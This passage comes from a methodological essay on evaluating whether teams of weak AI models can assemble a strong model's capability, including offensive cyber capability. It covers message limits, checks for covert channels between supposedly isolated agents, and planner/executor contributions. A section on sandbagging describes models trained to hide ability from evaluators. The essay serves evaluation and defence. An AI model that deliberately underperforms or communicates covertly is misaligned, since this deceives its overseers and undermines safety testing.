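| 10,000 | 50% / 45% | 50% / 6% | 19% / 5% |
| Full context | 52% | 52% | 50% |

When each fault is visible in a single file, messages make almost no difference. In the middle pattern, 100 tokens are enough to describe a rounding rule and its location, which closes 70% of the gap between no messages and full context. In the last pattern, even 10,000 tokens close only 31% of the gap. Without messages, the scores in the last two patterns are close to what we would expect for faults that span two files, since one component holds both files 10% of the time and a team with full context repairs about half of the faults.

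The team should succeed more often with real messages than with either shuffled messages or no messages. If real messages are better only than shuffled ones, the irrelevant text may have distracted the team. If they are better only than no messages, any text might have helped, as in the split-evidence experiment. With 100 programs, a success rate near 50% has a standard error of 5 percentage points, so the small differences in the first column could easily be chance.

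The other three controls each need their own version of this experiment. For example, experimenters could hold the total at 1,000 tokens and compare one round with ten, or keep the messages fixed and give each component 200, 400 or 1,000 files.

A team that fails at low doses may still be dangerous, because an attacker can let the components share everything. The full-context row is therefore the best estimate here of what the team could do. A task that needs information held together may also need a model that can take in a lot of text, but such a model isn't necessarily strong. Success at low doses is also dangerous, because an attacker could spread the components across several companies' services, and each company would see only a small part of the work.

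### Lost information or an unfamiliar format

A team limited to 100 tokens may fail because the necessary facts don't fit, or because its members have never had to write such short notes. Chu and Shen separate three requirements: the messages must have room for the necessary information, the sender must choose the right facts, and the reader must use them correctly.

Their lookup experiment shows how to separate these. With messages limited to 64 tokens, agents that asked first got all 100 answers right, while those that sent table entries without knowing the question got 74. The researchers then repeated the test in the same format, but told the agent with the table which entry the other one needed. Both methods got all 100 right, so the 26 failures had happened because the sender didn't know which entry to send and couldn't fit the whole table within the limit, not because of the format.

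A more compact code changed the result. Tables of up to 64 entries then fitted into 64 tokens, and sending the whole table at once worked as well as asking first. A token limit therefore restricts some teams much more than others, depending on how compactly they write. With 1,024 entries, the compact table fitted into 256 tokens, but the reader got only 22 of 25 answers right. It got all 25 when it could reason for longer, so the earlier errors came from misreading a message that contained the whole table.

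The billing experiment could use similar checks whenever success falls at a low dose.

- A programmer who knows the fault writes the best possible messages within the limit, using only facts from each sender's own files. If the team now succeeds, the necessary information fits.
- The experimenters search the team's real messages for those facts. If they are missing, the senders chose badly or didn't know what mattered.
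- One component receives all the relevant facts in the same format, with no limit on length. If it still fails, the trouble is in using the information.
- The team practises with short messages on spare programs before the test, and a team without limits gets the same amount of practice. If practice helps mainly the restricted team, part of its failure came from unfamiliarity.

The programmer's messages show whether the channel is big enough, but success with them shouldn't count as the team's own, because choosing which facts to send can give away the answer. The team may also need guidance as it practices. Ought expected its players to discover good strategies by competing, but found that a few people had to focus on developing strategies.

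### Checking for leaks

A limit on messages does little if the components can communicate in other ways. One component may leave notes in a shared folder, a code comment or a file's name. If two components use the same test program and both see its results, one can send the other a bit of information by making a test pass or fail. Components can also communicate through a search tool that displays recent queries, or through a coordinator that reads every component's work and then writes their instructions. Liu and colleagues count each successful reading of another agent's file as a message, which is a sensible way to handle shared files.

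Ought encountered this problem with human participants and called it information contamination. Some participants judged several steps of the same argument, so they knew more than they were supposed to. Ought tried to avoid such assignments, asked participants whether contamination had occurred, and excluded the affected judgements. With models, experimenters can start a new instance with an empty memory for each piece of work, which is more reliable than asking.

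In August 2026, METR reported that supposedly isolated agents in a test had been communicating, so experimenters should verify isolation before relying on it. They can put a different random six-digit number in each component's files, set the message limit to zero, and ask every component for the others' numbers. A guess at one number would be right about once in a million attempts, so even one correct answer is strong evidence of a leak. This tests whether components can find a channel when asked, so experimenters should also search the records of ordinary runs for the numbers.

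The exclusive-or task can also help detect hidden communication. Three components that each know one bit and can't communicate should get the answer right half the time, however capable they are. The probability of getting 70 or more right out of 100 by luck is about 1 in 25,000, so if they do, the experimenters should look for a hidden channel before running the billing programs.

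## Separating the planner's contribution from the executor's

In a team of weak models, the planner decides what to do next and the executor carries it out. The team might repair only 10% of the billing programs because it looks in the wrong files, or because it finds the fault but botches the repair. Experimenters can't distinguish these causes by limiting messages, but they can by using a stronger model in one role at a time. Someone with limited access to a strong model would want to use it in the role that needs it most, so the result also matters to those who control that access.

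### The two-by-two experiment

The experiment needs a weak and a strong planner, and a weak and a strong executor. All four pairings attempt the same tasks with the same tools, prompts and budget. Suppose the pairings repair the following shares of the billing programs.

| | Weak executor | Strong executor |
|---|---|---|
| Weak planner | 10% | 20% |
| Strong planner | 40% | 60% |

A strong planner adds 30 percentage points if the executor is weak and 40 if it is strong. A strong executor adds 10 points or 20, depending on the planner. To get one figure for each role, experimenters can use the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages what a role adds over every order in which the upgrades could happen. Two roles have two possible orders, so the values are

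planner: ½(40 − 10) + ½(60 − 20) = 35 points

executor: ½(20 − 10) + ½(60 − 40) = 15 points.

The two contributions add up to the full gain of 50 points. The difference between them, here 20 points, always equals the difference between the two mixed teams' scores (40% and 20%), so an experimenter who only wants to know which role matters more can compare those two scores.

The interaction term measures whether the upgrades help each other:

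60 − 40 − 20 + 10 = 10 points.

A positive interaction means that strengthening one role raises the score more when the other role is also strong, while a negative one means that strength in either role can partly replace strength in the other. Shapley values hide the interaction because they split it equally between the roles. If the four scores were 0%, 0%, 0% and 50%, each role would get 25 points, although neither upgrade raises the score alone. Experimenters should therefore publish all four scores.

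The interaction also depends on the scale. In the example, a strong planner multiplies the odds of success by six with either executor (from 1/9 to 2/3, and from 1/4 to 3/2), so there is no interaction on the log-odds scale. The interaction is also hard to measure precisely. With 100 independent programs in each cell, its standard error is about 8.5 points, twice that of each Shapley value, so an interaction of 10 points could easily be due to chance.

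A verifier adds a third role, and three roles at two strengths make eight teams. The Shapley value now gives a weight of one third to what a role adds when both other roles are weak, one third to what it adds when both are strong, and one sixth to each of the two cases in between. Suppose the scores above came from teams with a weak verifier, and a strong verifier raises 10% to 15%, 40% to 50%, 20% to 25% and 60% to 70%. The verifier's value is then

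5/3 + 10/6 + 5/6 + 10/3 = 7.5 points.

The planner's value becomes 37.5 and the executor's stays at 15, which adds up to the new total gain of 60. But all eight teams have a verifier, so comparing them can't show whether a team would do better without one. Testing this would require four more teams.

### Experiments in which the planner mattered more

*PEAR* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested planner–executor teams on 84 simulated tasks in banking, workplace messaging, travel booking and office work, and ran each pairing five times. It concluded that a weak planner lowers a team's performance more than a weak executor does. For three model families, it reports results for all four pairings of weak and strong models, which is enough to calculate Shapley values.

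| Weak and strong model | Both weak | Strong planner only | Strong executor only | Both strong | Planner's value | Executor's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano, GPT-5-mini | 57.7% | 71.8% | 48.7% | 70.2% | 17.8 | −5.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29.6% | 40.8% | 33.8% | 64.4% | 20.9 | 13.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 | 76.2% | 75.0% | 78.1% | 79.0% | −0.2 | 3.0 |

The results for the GPT models clearly support the conclusion. The DeepSeek models perform so similarly on these tasks that swapping them tests very little. With the Gemini models, the planner's value is higher, but the interaction is 19 points. The strong planner adds only 11 points when its executor is weak, which is less than a third of the gain from upgrading both.

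Part of the planner's advantage came from its memory of earlier steps. In a separate test, Dong and colleagues found that giving the planner this memory raised scores by roughly 10 to 30 points, while giving the executor a memory as well added little for most pairs.

Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Planner Matters!*, studied web browsing with three roles. The planner looks at the page and updates its plan at every step, an actor turns the current subgoal into a click or some typing, and a memory manager supplies notes from earlier tasks. On shopping, map and recipe sites, they enlarged the model in one role at a time and fitted the line

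success rate = α log(model size) + β.

The slope α was 16.0 for the planner, 12.0 for the actor and 5.6 for the memory manager. If the logarithm is base 10, which would fit the scores, a planner ten times larger was associated with success about 16 points higher.

The planner's lead over the actor is modest. The largest model was Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose size is not public, so any slope that includes it depends on a guess about its size. The slopes from enlarging each role separately add up to 33.6, but enlarging all three together gave a slope of only 15.6. The upgrades therefore seem to largely substitute for each other, although the line for all three roles fitted the data loosely. A training experiment is more direct evidence of the planner's importance. When Wu and colleagues trained only the planner, the average success rate on four websites was 48%, compared with 40% when they trained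 only the actor.

*Multi-Agent Computer Use* (Koh, Salakhutdinov and Fried, 2026) reports the most striking result for a strong planner. A manager model splits each task into subtasks for several workers, which operate computers by looking at screenshots, clicking and typing. Qwen3.5-4B, an open 4-billion-parameter model, completed 25.0% of 36 desktop tasks alone and 58.3% with Claude Opus 4.6 as its manager. It completed 41.7% under Qwen3.6-27B and 33.3% under GPT-5.4-mini. With Opus as manager, replacing the 4B worker with the 27B model raised the score only to 66.7%. The results cover only three of the four planner-executor combinations needed to calculate Shapley values, and 36 tasks leave a wide margin of error (about 42% to 73% for the 58.3% score).

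Opus's initial plan contributed very little. When Opus could plan only once, the team scored 27.8%, one more task than the worker completed alone. With up to ten revisions, the team reached 58.3%. After each subtask, Opus checked the latest screenshots and could rewrite the remaining instructions, add subtasks or send a worker back to continue. Most of the gain therefore came from Opus monitoring and correcting the work as it progressed.

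This suggests that Opus may simply have been passing its own knowledge to the worker. Koh and colleagues reply that teams also improved when Qwen3.6-27B was both manager and worker. The evidence for this is convincing on long web-browsing tasks, where success rose from 8.5% for the model alone to 32.0% for the team, close to the 34.0% with Opus as manager. It is much weaker on desktop tasks, the kind on which the 4B worker improved so much. On all 369 desktop tasks, Qwen3.6-27B scored 43.8% alone, 44.9% as its own manager and 48.5% with Opus as manager.

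### Experiments in which the critical role changed

*Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments* (Jiang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) applied the two-by-two design and Shapley calculation to five kinds of work. In most of the comparisons below, the weak and strong models are smaller and larger models from the same open family. The last row compares two models run through commercial services.

| Work | Weak and strong model | Both weak | Strong planner only | Strong executor only | Both strong | Planner's value | Executor's value |
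|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical records | Qwen3.5-4B, 27B | 60.0% | 88.0% | 62.0% | 92.0% | 29.0 | 3.0 |
| Questions on company filings | Qwen3.5-4B, 27B | 28.7% | 20.0% | 60.0% | 57.3% | −5.7 | 34.3 |
| General tool use | GPT-OSS-20B, 120B | 18.7% | 24.6% | 38.8% | 29.8% | −1.5 | 12.6 |
| Competition mathematics | GPT-OSS-20B, 120B | 50.0% | 43.8% | 75.0% | 75.0% | −3.1 | 28.1 |
| Software repair | Qwen3.5-4B, 27B | 28.2% | 40.3% | 19.8% | 47.6% | 20.0 | −0.5 |
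| Software repair | MiniMax-M2.7, GLM-5.1 | 20.2% | 54.7% | 52.0% | 68.0% | 25.3 | 22.6 |

A strong planner helped most with medical records, where the main difficulty is choosing the right query. A strong executor helped most with company filings and mathematics, which involve long sequences of searches or calculations. On company filings, a 4B planner with a 27B executor did slightly better than two 27B models.

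Results from one software repair benchmark show why the interaction between planner and executor matters. The interaction was +16 points with the Qwen models, where a strong executor with a weak planner did worse than two weak models. It was −19 points with the commercial models, where upgrading either the planner or the executor alone captured about two thirds of the gain from upgrading both. "The planner is critical" would therefore be a fair summary of only the Qwen result.

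The researchers found the same pattern when they mixed open and commercial models, except for a tie on medical records. In that comparison, however, the paper gives two different figures for tool use with GLM-5.1 planning and Qwen3.5-27B executing, 28.4% in one place and 67.0% in another, and doesn't explain the difference.

The experiments also included a verifier that criticises the plan before the executor starts. With MiniMax-M2.7 as executor on the tool-use tasks, a GLM-5.1 planner scored 69.9% without a verifier and 83.8% with GPT-5.4 as verifier. GPT-5.4 was the better planner, scoring 80.4%, but the score fell to 75.3% when GLM-5.1 verified its plans. A strong verifier that can send a plan back with comments is in effect a second planner, so researchers who describe a planner as weak should also check the strength of whatever reviews its plans.

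*TeamBench* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) separates the roles with access controls. The planner reads the full requirements but can't touch the files, the executor edits the files but sees only a short brief, and the verifier reads the requirements and the executor's evidence, then approves or rejects the work. One small model each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI filled the three roles in all 27 combinations, on 25 tasks. Teams with the Anthropic model as executor scored about 3 points higher than the others. Among the verifiers, the OpenAI model had the best team results. The choice of planner made no clear difference.

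This is weak evidence that planning doesn't matter. The models come from different companies but are all small, and the experiment didn't compare sizes within a company. The ranking of the 27 teams also changed almost completely from one set of runs to the next. The plans may also have had little influence, and a better planner can't help an executor that ignores it. On 15 tasks, the planners' messages contained 79% of the key terms in the requirements, but only 24% appeared in the executors' commands and results. An executor can follow a requirement without repeating its wording, so the share they followed is higher.

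When verifiers gave a verdict on work that had failed the automatic tests, they approved it 49% of the time. On a separate set of 155 tasks, with Gemini 3 Flash in every role, removing the verifier raised the average partial score by 5.5 points. Researchers who compared only weak and strong verifiers could have missed this improvement.

### Why the findings differ

The planners with the largest effects stayed involved throughout the task. In *PEAR*, *Planner Matters!* and the computer-use study, the planner saw the results of each step and could change course. In the Shapley study, the planner wrote one plan at the start and the executor handled everything afterwards. On company filings, one planner wrote an average of 634 tokens per task, while its executor read 239,071. If planning means deciding what to do next, the executor did much of it, and a study that counted those decisions as the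 planner's work would have reported a larger effect for the planner. The computer-use study's 27.8% with a fixed plan fits this explanation.

The arrangement can't explain everything, because medical records and software repair needed a strong planner even under the single-plan design. Tasks differ in whether the difficulty lies in one early choice or in hundreds of small steps. Comparing two models that plan equally well will also make planning look unimportant, as happens with the DeepSeek models in *PEAR* and may happen in *TeamBench*. A larger model may not be better in a given role. On company filings, the 27B model planned worse than the 4B one.

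A finding about which role needs the stronger model therefore applies only to the tasks, models and ways of organising the team that were tested. For the billing programs, experimenters should run the four pairings twice, once with a planner that writes a single plan and once with a planner that sees each result. If the planner contributes much more in the second version, the task mainly requires reacting to what the team discovers.

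### Cyber offence with specialised software

*Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) divides planning and execution between a language model and specialised software. The model plans an attack on a network by choosing high-level actions, such as surveying part of the network, and the software carries them out. Other software tracks what the system has learned and which machines it controls, so the model doesn't have to hold all of this in its context.

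Incalmo was tested on MHBench, a set of 40 emulated networks with 22 to 50 machines each. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the planner, it reached at least one important machine or set of data in 37 of the networks. The best earlier type of system, in which Sonnet 4 wrote its own low-level commands, did so in 3. On ten of the networks, models that wrote their own commands had carried out at most 30% of the necessary steps. With smaller models such as Claude Haiku 3.5, Incalmo also succeeded in most of the networks.

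The software is a strong component, so this result does not show that weak models can attack networks just by dividing the work. Security experts' knowledge went into the software's actions, and the software also does some of the planning, because it decides which actions the model can choose from. Singer and colleagues tested variations of the system and found that the choice of model was not critical and that the high-level actions mattered more than model size. This answers the suspicion that Sonnet 4 was responsible for the success, but it also means that the software supplied most of the ability that the smaller models lacked.

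But the software may not be enough by itself. Caldera, a conventional tool with more than 1,000 ready-made actions and no language model, made little progress on the ten networks. Its actions differ from Incalmo's, so a better test would keep Incalmo's software and replace the model with a simple fixed rule for choosing actions. If the rule succeeded on most of the networks, the model's contribution would be small.

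Singer and colleagues have released the software, so an attacker could still use it, and it deals with known flaws. The result is therefore relevant to ordinary networks that have not fixed such flaws. However, it shows little about whether weak models could break into a network like Zero Energy, where nobody had planted a way in.

### What success with a strong planner leaves open

In the invented billing results, adding a strong planner raises success from 10% to 40%, but someone with only weak models still gets 10%. The 40% result shows that the strong model is needed for planning, so it belongs with the results for strong decomposers on the ladder described earlier. If a weak planner succeeds with a strong executor, the strong model is needed for execution, and that result doesn't show that weak models suffice either.

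The mixed team may even do worse than its strong member alone. Koh and colleagues cite a score of 72.7% for Opus 4.6 alone on the full set of desktop tasks, compared with 58.3% for Opus managing the 4B worker on 36 of them. The task sets differ, but the scores give no reason to think the worker added any ability Opus lacked. As with a strong decomposer, experimenters should also test the strong planner alone.

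Mixed teams are still worth testing because they show how much access to a strong model an attacker would need. If a few hundred tokens of planning are enough, rationing access to the strong model offers little protection. If the strong planner has to monitor every step, its provider has many more chances to notice the misuse.

Researchers should spend most of their effort on improving the team in which both models are weak, since the hypothesis is about that team. The weak planner may need different help from the strong one, such as more chances to revise its plan or several plans to choose from, so reusing prompts tuned for the strong planner may not be enough.

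### Planners that do the executor's work

A planner can solve the task itself and put the solution in its instructions. If it tells the executor to replace a specific line in the refund function, rather than to find where the program rounds refunds, the executor only has to make the edit. The Shapley study instructed planners to write plans that require "ZERO judgment calls" from the executor and to give the exact tool and arguments for every step. That may be good engineering, but it means that when a strong planner is paired with a weak executor, the strong model could be solving nearly all of the task.

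One check is to cap the length of instructions. Experimenters could run the strong planner with each executor at limits of 50, 200 and 1,000 tokens per instruction. If the weak executor does well only with long instructions while the strong one manages with short ones, the planner was probably using the extra text to do some of the weak executor's work. As with other message caps, the planner should practise writing short instructions before the test. A complete repair may still fit into 20 tokens, so reviewers who don't know the results should also read a sample of instructions and mark any that contain the solution. The software can also reject instructions that include code.

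Another check is to record the strong planner's plans and replay them with different executors. Suppose the plans lead to repairs in 40% of programs with the weak executor, 38% with a much weaker one and 35% with a simple program that only runs the commands in the plan. Then the planner is contributing almost all of the skill needed for the repairs. If the much weaker executor instead repairs only 5%, the weak executor was contributing skill too. Replaying also gives every executor the same plans, so the planner can't adjust its instructions to suit a weak executor.

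Replays are harder with a planner that reacts to results, because its later instructions refer to results specific to the original executor's run. Experimenters can save the state of a run just before an instruction, then start each executor from that state with the same instruction. This measures how well the executors handle single instructions, but measuring whole tasks still requires the full two-by-two experiment.

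It also helps to record which agent did what, because success rates alone can miss differences in how the work was divided. In *TeamBench*, verifiers tried to edit the executor's code 256 times in teams whose roles were set only by prompts, but 72 times in teams whose roles were enforced by access controls. The two groups still passed statistically similar shares of the tasks. Executors did their own planning more often under access controls, 416 times compared with 261, so the controls didn't stop work from moving between roles.

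An executor that plans for itself can make a weak planner look good. When the task is to repair a billing program, experimenters can test for this by giving the executor a plan written for a different one. If a strong executor repairs 20% of the programs with a weak planner's real plans and 19% with mismatched ones, the planner contributed almost nothing, and the team's result mostly measures the executor working alone.

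## How much a negative result shows

Suppose the experimenters try three designs for a team of weak models, and the best repairs only 12 of the 100 billing programs. One successful design would have proved that weak models can be combined to do the task, but this failure is evidence mainly against the three designs tested, because a different design might still work.

A team has far more possible designs than a single model. With 10 candidate prompts and 4 sets of tools, an experimenter can set up one model in 40 ways. The same experimenter can set up a planner, an executor and a verifier, each with its own prompt and tools, in 40³ = 64,000 ways. If any of five models can fill each role and the team can use any of four channels, the number rises to 32 million, not counting differences in training. Most of these teams would perform alike, so nobody has to try them all. But a planner's prompt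 may help only if the executor's prompt suits it, so changing one part at a time can miss a combination that works.

### What a failed search does to belief

Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect. Let π be the probability, before the experiment, that a working composite exists. Let d be the detection probability, the chance that the search would find a working composite if there is one. If the search never reports a false success, the probability after a failure is

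π(1 − d) / (1 − πd).

If the prior probability π that the weaker models can be combined to produce the capability is 50%, a failed search lowers it only to 41% when the search had a 30% chance of finding a working combination if one exists. A failed search with a 90% chance lowers it to 9%.

| Belief before | After failure, d = 30% | d = 60% | d = 90% | d = 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15% | 9% | 2% | 0.2% |
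| 50% | 41% | 29% | 9% | 1% |
| 80% | 74% | 62% | 29% | 4% |

Two people who agree about the experiment can still disagree about the result if their initial estimates were far apart. Someone who began with an 80% estimate that the capability could be assembled may reasonably still put the chance at 29% after a very good search finds nothing. It's usually more productive for them to argue about d, the probability that the search would have succeeded if the capability could be assembled, than about their initial estimates.

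For example, Sander and colleagues found that GPT-5-nano did no better in teams than alone, but they tested one way of organising the team. A reader who gives that design a 30% chance of revealing a benefit, if any design could, should move from 50% to 41%. (The same applies to the negative result from Semgrep, a code-security company, in the dispute over small models and Claude Mythos Preview.)

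### Estimating the detection probability

In the billing experiment, d is the product of three chances. Suppose that if a working composite exists, there is a 40% chance that the three designs include one. If they do, suppose there is an 80% chance that testing on the 30 practice programs identifies it, and then a 98% chance that it scores above 39 in the final test. This makes d 31%. Experimenters can calculate or simulate the last two chances, but the 40%, which matters most, is a guess.

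Positive controls can replace part of the guess with a measurement. The idea comes from work on single models. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), trained models to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password. Because they had hidden it themselves, they could tell whether each method recovered all of it. Further training on a single good example was often enough to recover most of the ability on tasks with long answers, while multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples.

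For teams, one group of experimenters would prepare tasks for which they already have a working team of weak models, and keep each team's design secret. A second group would search for a working team for each task, with the same budget and methods as in the real experiment. The share of these solvable tasks on which the second group succeeds estimates d. The set should also include tasks that the first group believes no team of weak models can do, so that the second group can't assume a solution exists.

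Ten controls give only a rough estimate of d. If the searchers succeed on 9 of the 10, the 95% interval for d is about 60% to 98%, so a failure on the real task lowers a 50% belief to somewhere between 29% and 2%. If they succeed on 3 of the 10, the same failure lowers it to somewhere between 47% and 28%.

Planted solutions may also be easier to find than natural ones, since people tend to plant designs that other people would think of. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) similarly warn in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that hide ability for other reasons. *The Elicitation Game* used an extra training method to make hidden abilities harder to recover. Controls for teams should vary in difficulty, and some should have solutions that need an unusual channel or several rounds of revision.

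Comparing two independent searches gives another estimate of the detection rate, the share of solvable tasks that a search solves. Suppose two groups look for working composites on 40 harmless tasks. One succeeds on 12 and the other on 10, including 6 that both solve. The first group solved 6 of the second group's 10, so its detection rate is about 60%. The same reasoning puts the number of solvable tasks at 12 × 10 / 6 = 20, of which the groups together solved 16. If both groups mostly solve the easy tasks, which seems likely, this method overestimates the detection rate and underestimates the number of solvable tasks.

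### When a cap causes the failure

When AISI estimates models' time horizons in cyber offence, it limits them to 2.5 million tokens per task and gives them only a simple scaffold. This keeps results comparable over time. Without the token cap, the newest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon. AISI says the setup "understates what frontier models can do". Under the cap, GPT-5.5 succeeded on every attempt at five of the six longest tasks. Once AISI removed the cap, the model also solved the sixth on every attempt, so its lower success rate on that task under the cap did not show the limit of its ability.

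The token cap is sensible for tracking progress, but it makes a failed test weak evidence that a model can't do something. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the budget from 2.5 to 50 million tokens increased the strongest models' time horizon at 80% success from roughly 2 hours to 14. The cap even affects the trend, which was about 60% steeper at the larger budget for models released over the past year.

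Tasks that take skilled humans longer also needed more tokens to solve, so a fixed token limit cuts off the longest tasks first. No model completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. In a test that varies both component strength and task length, failures on the longest tasks are therefore the least informative, unless the token budget grows with task length.

Larger budgets are often affordable. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, about 8% of tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens, and the average run at the higher limit cost around $10. A team of ten models will need more, but an experimenter who stops at 2.5 million tokens to save money should say so in the report.

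Testers can also check whether a cap caused a failure. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) tests whether agents can turn their abilities into cheap, reusable products within 5 million tokens. Many runs hit the limit, so the researchers repeated the experiment without stopping agents that exceeded it. Some agents improved substantially, but agents in general still fell short. One had submitted an incomplete file with almost all of its tokens unused. However, the agents in the repeat were still told the limit and may have planned around it.

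Reading the records of the runs can reveal other causes of a negative result, such as a broken tool or a message that never arrived. This is feasible even for large experiments. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* covers 6,390 runs by nine models on 71 security puzzles.

### Performance against effort, and when to stop

If a team's score is still rising when the experiment ends, it is only a lower bound on what the team can do. Experimenters should plot the score against tokens, and separately against the hours people spend improving the team and the number of designs they try.

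*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) defines a plateau in a way that could serve as a stopping rule. The paper divides the gain from the last doubling of the token budget by log₁₀2 to get the rate of improvement per tenfold increase, and calls the remaining growth weak if that rate is below one percentage point. By this measure, all ten models studied on AISI's security puzzles were still improving at 50 million tokens.

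The rule needs a lot of data. On 100 billing programs, one extra repair from the last doubling is a gain of 1 point, or 3.3 points per tenfold increase, so the team meets the criterion only if the doubling produces no extra repairs. Even that result is compatible with a true gain of up to 3 points, or 10 points per tenfold increase. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) recommends comparing budgets by checking which completed runs would have succeeded under a lower limit. This removes the random variation between separate runs, but the sample is still 100 programs.

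A model that gains little from longer runs may still gain from repeated attempts. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, longer runs added almost nothing. But when McFadyen and colleagues scored answers as pass or fail and split the same total budget among ten attempts, the share of questions with at least one passing answer rose from 50% to 78%. Performance can also level off for different reasons. On The Last Ones, Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped improving because it had apparently reached the limit of its ability, while Mythos Preview levelled off when it was already completing most of the steps.

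Experimenters should register the stopping rule in advance. Otherwise, someone who doubts that the capability can be assembled could give up early. The billing teams, for example, might stop when 40 more hours of development and ten more designs add no more than one repair on practice programs, or when they reach 400 hours. If the search ends at 400 hours with scores still rising, the report should say that the team hadn't reached a plateau.

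Irregular, a security company that worked with AISI, suggests finding the budget at which the cost per success is lowest. This helps estimate what an attack would cost, but it can't guide a search that has produced no successes.

### Independent teams and prizes

When experimenters build a weak team and conclude that it can't be improved, that conclusion partly reflects their own skill. In *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, Petrov and Volkov (2025) invited outsiders to enter AI agents in a security competition with 20 puzzles and $7,500 in prizes. They chose the puzzles expecting AI to solve about half. Four of the seven agents solved 19, while an agent that the organisers had developed earlier solved 14.

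At a second, harder event with 62 puzzles, one outside agent solved 20 and the organisers' three agents solved 5, 3 and 2. About two thirds of the puzzles required working with remote machines, which the organisers had not designed their software to do. Someone who had seen only their agents would have badly underestimated what AI could do, for a reason unrelated to the models. Petrov and Volkov also cite an older set of security puzzles on which the reported success rate rose from 40% to 92% after five weeks of work on the agent.

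Hours of work are a poor measure of this kind of effort. In the first competition, one entrant spent about 500 hours on an agent and another spent 17, and both agents solved 19 puzzles. But 19 is almost the maximum, so the 500-hour agent may have been better in ways that only harder puzzles would show.

Using several teams can greatly raise the chance of detecting a dangerous capability if the teams think differently. Suppose five independent teams each have a 30% chance of detecting the capability if it can be assembled. Together they have an 83% chance, so if all of them fail, a 50% belief that it can be assembled drops to 14%. Now suppose there is a 50% chance that none of the teams would consider any design that works, and that otherwise each team has an independent 60% chance of success. One team's chance is still 30%, but five teams together have only about a 50% chance, and if they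 all fail, the belief drops only to 34%.

A prize doesn't guarantee variety either. Petrov and Volkov invited nine start-ups that build offensive security agents, and none accepted, though one they hadn't invited did enter. A contest for teams of weak models should probably recruit people from different fields and pay some of them to try designs the others consider unpromising.

### Letting the models improve the team

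An attacker can also use the models to find a better design. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) tested this with one open 32-billion-parameter model and no help from people or stronger models. The original agent solved 58% of a set of school-level security puzzles in one attempt. The researchers could raise its success rate by more than 40% relative to that baseline with eight hours on a single processor, costing under $36.

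Part of the gain came from retrying, since the improved agent was allowed several attempts. But the model did best when it rewrote its instructions after each failure instead of retrying with the same ones. Training the model on 33 of its own successful runs also helped with new puzzles, although too much training made its attempts less varied. The model could also design a better workflow for itself, though the results varied a lot between versions. This is the closest of these methods to a weak model organising its own team. Wei and colleagues ask evaluators to keep raising the number of attempts and rounds until scores stop improving, and to show that the scores have levelled off.

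There is much less evidence about training components to cooperate. The second round of training in He and colleagues' study made the team cheaper to run but no more accurate. *Cyber-Zero* (2025) trained single agents, and raised a 14-billion-parameter model's single-attempt success rate on one set of security puzzles from 2.0% to 7.7%. The trained model also did better than the untrained one when both had up to five attempts. A failed experiment with untrained components therefore doesn't test what an attacker could do by training downloaded models.

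Experimenters who train the components have to retest each one alone afterwards. A rise from 2.0% to 7.7% would put a component above the 5% limit in the billing form.

### Components that hide their ability

A component may also perform below its ability on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues at AISI, FAR.AI and Anthropic studied whether evaluators could detect it. One group prepared five models, two of them trained to underperform under some conditions, and a second group had to identify which ones. Without training the models, the second group judged only one of the five correctly and wrongly labeled all three normal models as sandbagging. When it could train them, it judged two correctly.

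Removing the underperformance was easier than detecting it. Training on a single correct example of the task restored full performance in every underperforming model, but it sometimes improved the honest models too. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that ten models across a practice game and the main game are too few to estimate a detection rate. They also think current models may be unlikely to get past basic monitoring.

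Hidden ability could distort a team's result in either direction. If a component underperforms during the team's run, the team may fail at a task it could do. If it underperforms only when tested alone, a strong model looks weak and the team's success seems to come from cooperation. Training each component on a few examples before both tests is a reasonable precaution, but this is harder for a long team task because somebody first has to produce a good example of the whole team's work.

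### Tuning only one side

Testers make the opposite error when they spend weeks improving the team but run the strong model with its default settings. Suppose a carefully tuned weak team had scored 80% on the older security puzzles that Petrov and Volkov describe. It would seem to have easily beaten the strong model if compared with the original 40%, but it would have lost to the 92% reached after five weeks of work.

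Careless testing of the strong baseline doesn't affect whether the team reaches the danger level, but careless testing of a component can undermine the claim. If a component repairs 4 of the 100 billing programs with a careless prompt and 30 with a good one, it is above the limit. A team that includes it and repairs 60 therefore doesn't confirm the claim. Even one successful team proves the claim only if the experimenters tried hard to make its components succeed alone.

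AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from July 2025, calls for an appropriate baseline, a chosen type of analysis, a pilot study, and the reporting of negative as well as positive results. It lists setups with several model instances as one elicitation method among others, so a team of models should be compared with the other methods too. Experimenters could give three groups equal time and money, one to improve the team of models, one to improve a single component model on its own, and one to improve the strong model, and pay each group according to its own score.

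### Claims limited by effort, actor and date

A negative result is evidence, even though no experiment can rule out that better elicitation would have worked. Greenblatt and colleagues make the same point about a single model, which might always have an undiscovered prompt that brings out the missing ability. If this were a reason to ignore negative results, it would apply equally to a two-day search and to a two-year search by fifty groups, although the second is plainly better evidence.

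A negative result is best reported as a limited claim, such as "As of October 2026, three skilled programmers with $50,000, three months and models available for download have less than a 5% chance of building a weak team that repairs half of these programs." Another group with the same resources could prove this wrong. It is also closer to what a defender needs to know, because an attacker also has to find a working design. AISI notes that malicious actors differ in technical skill, knowledge of the subject and access to computing, so a search suited to a lone amateur is little evidence of what a government could do.

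The claim also has to allow for the number of attackers. If 50 groups each have an independent 5% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is 92%. If one group publishes its design, the others no longer need to search for one.

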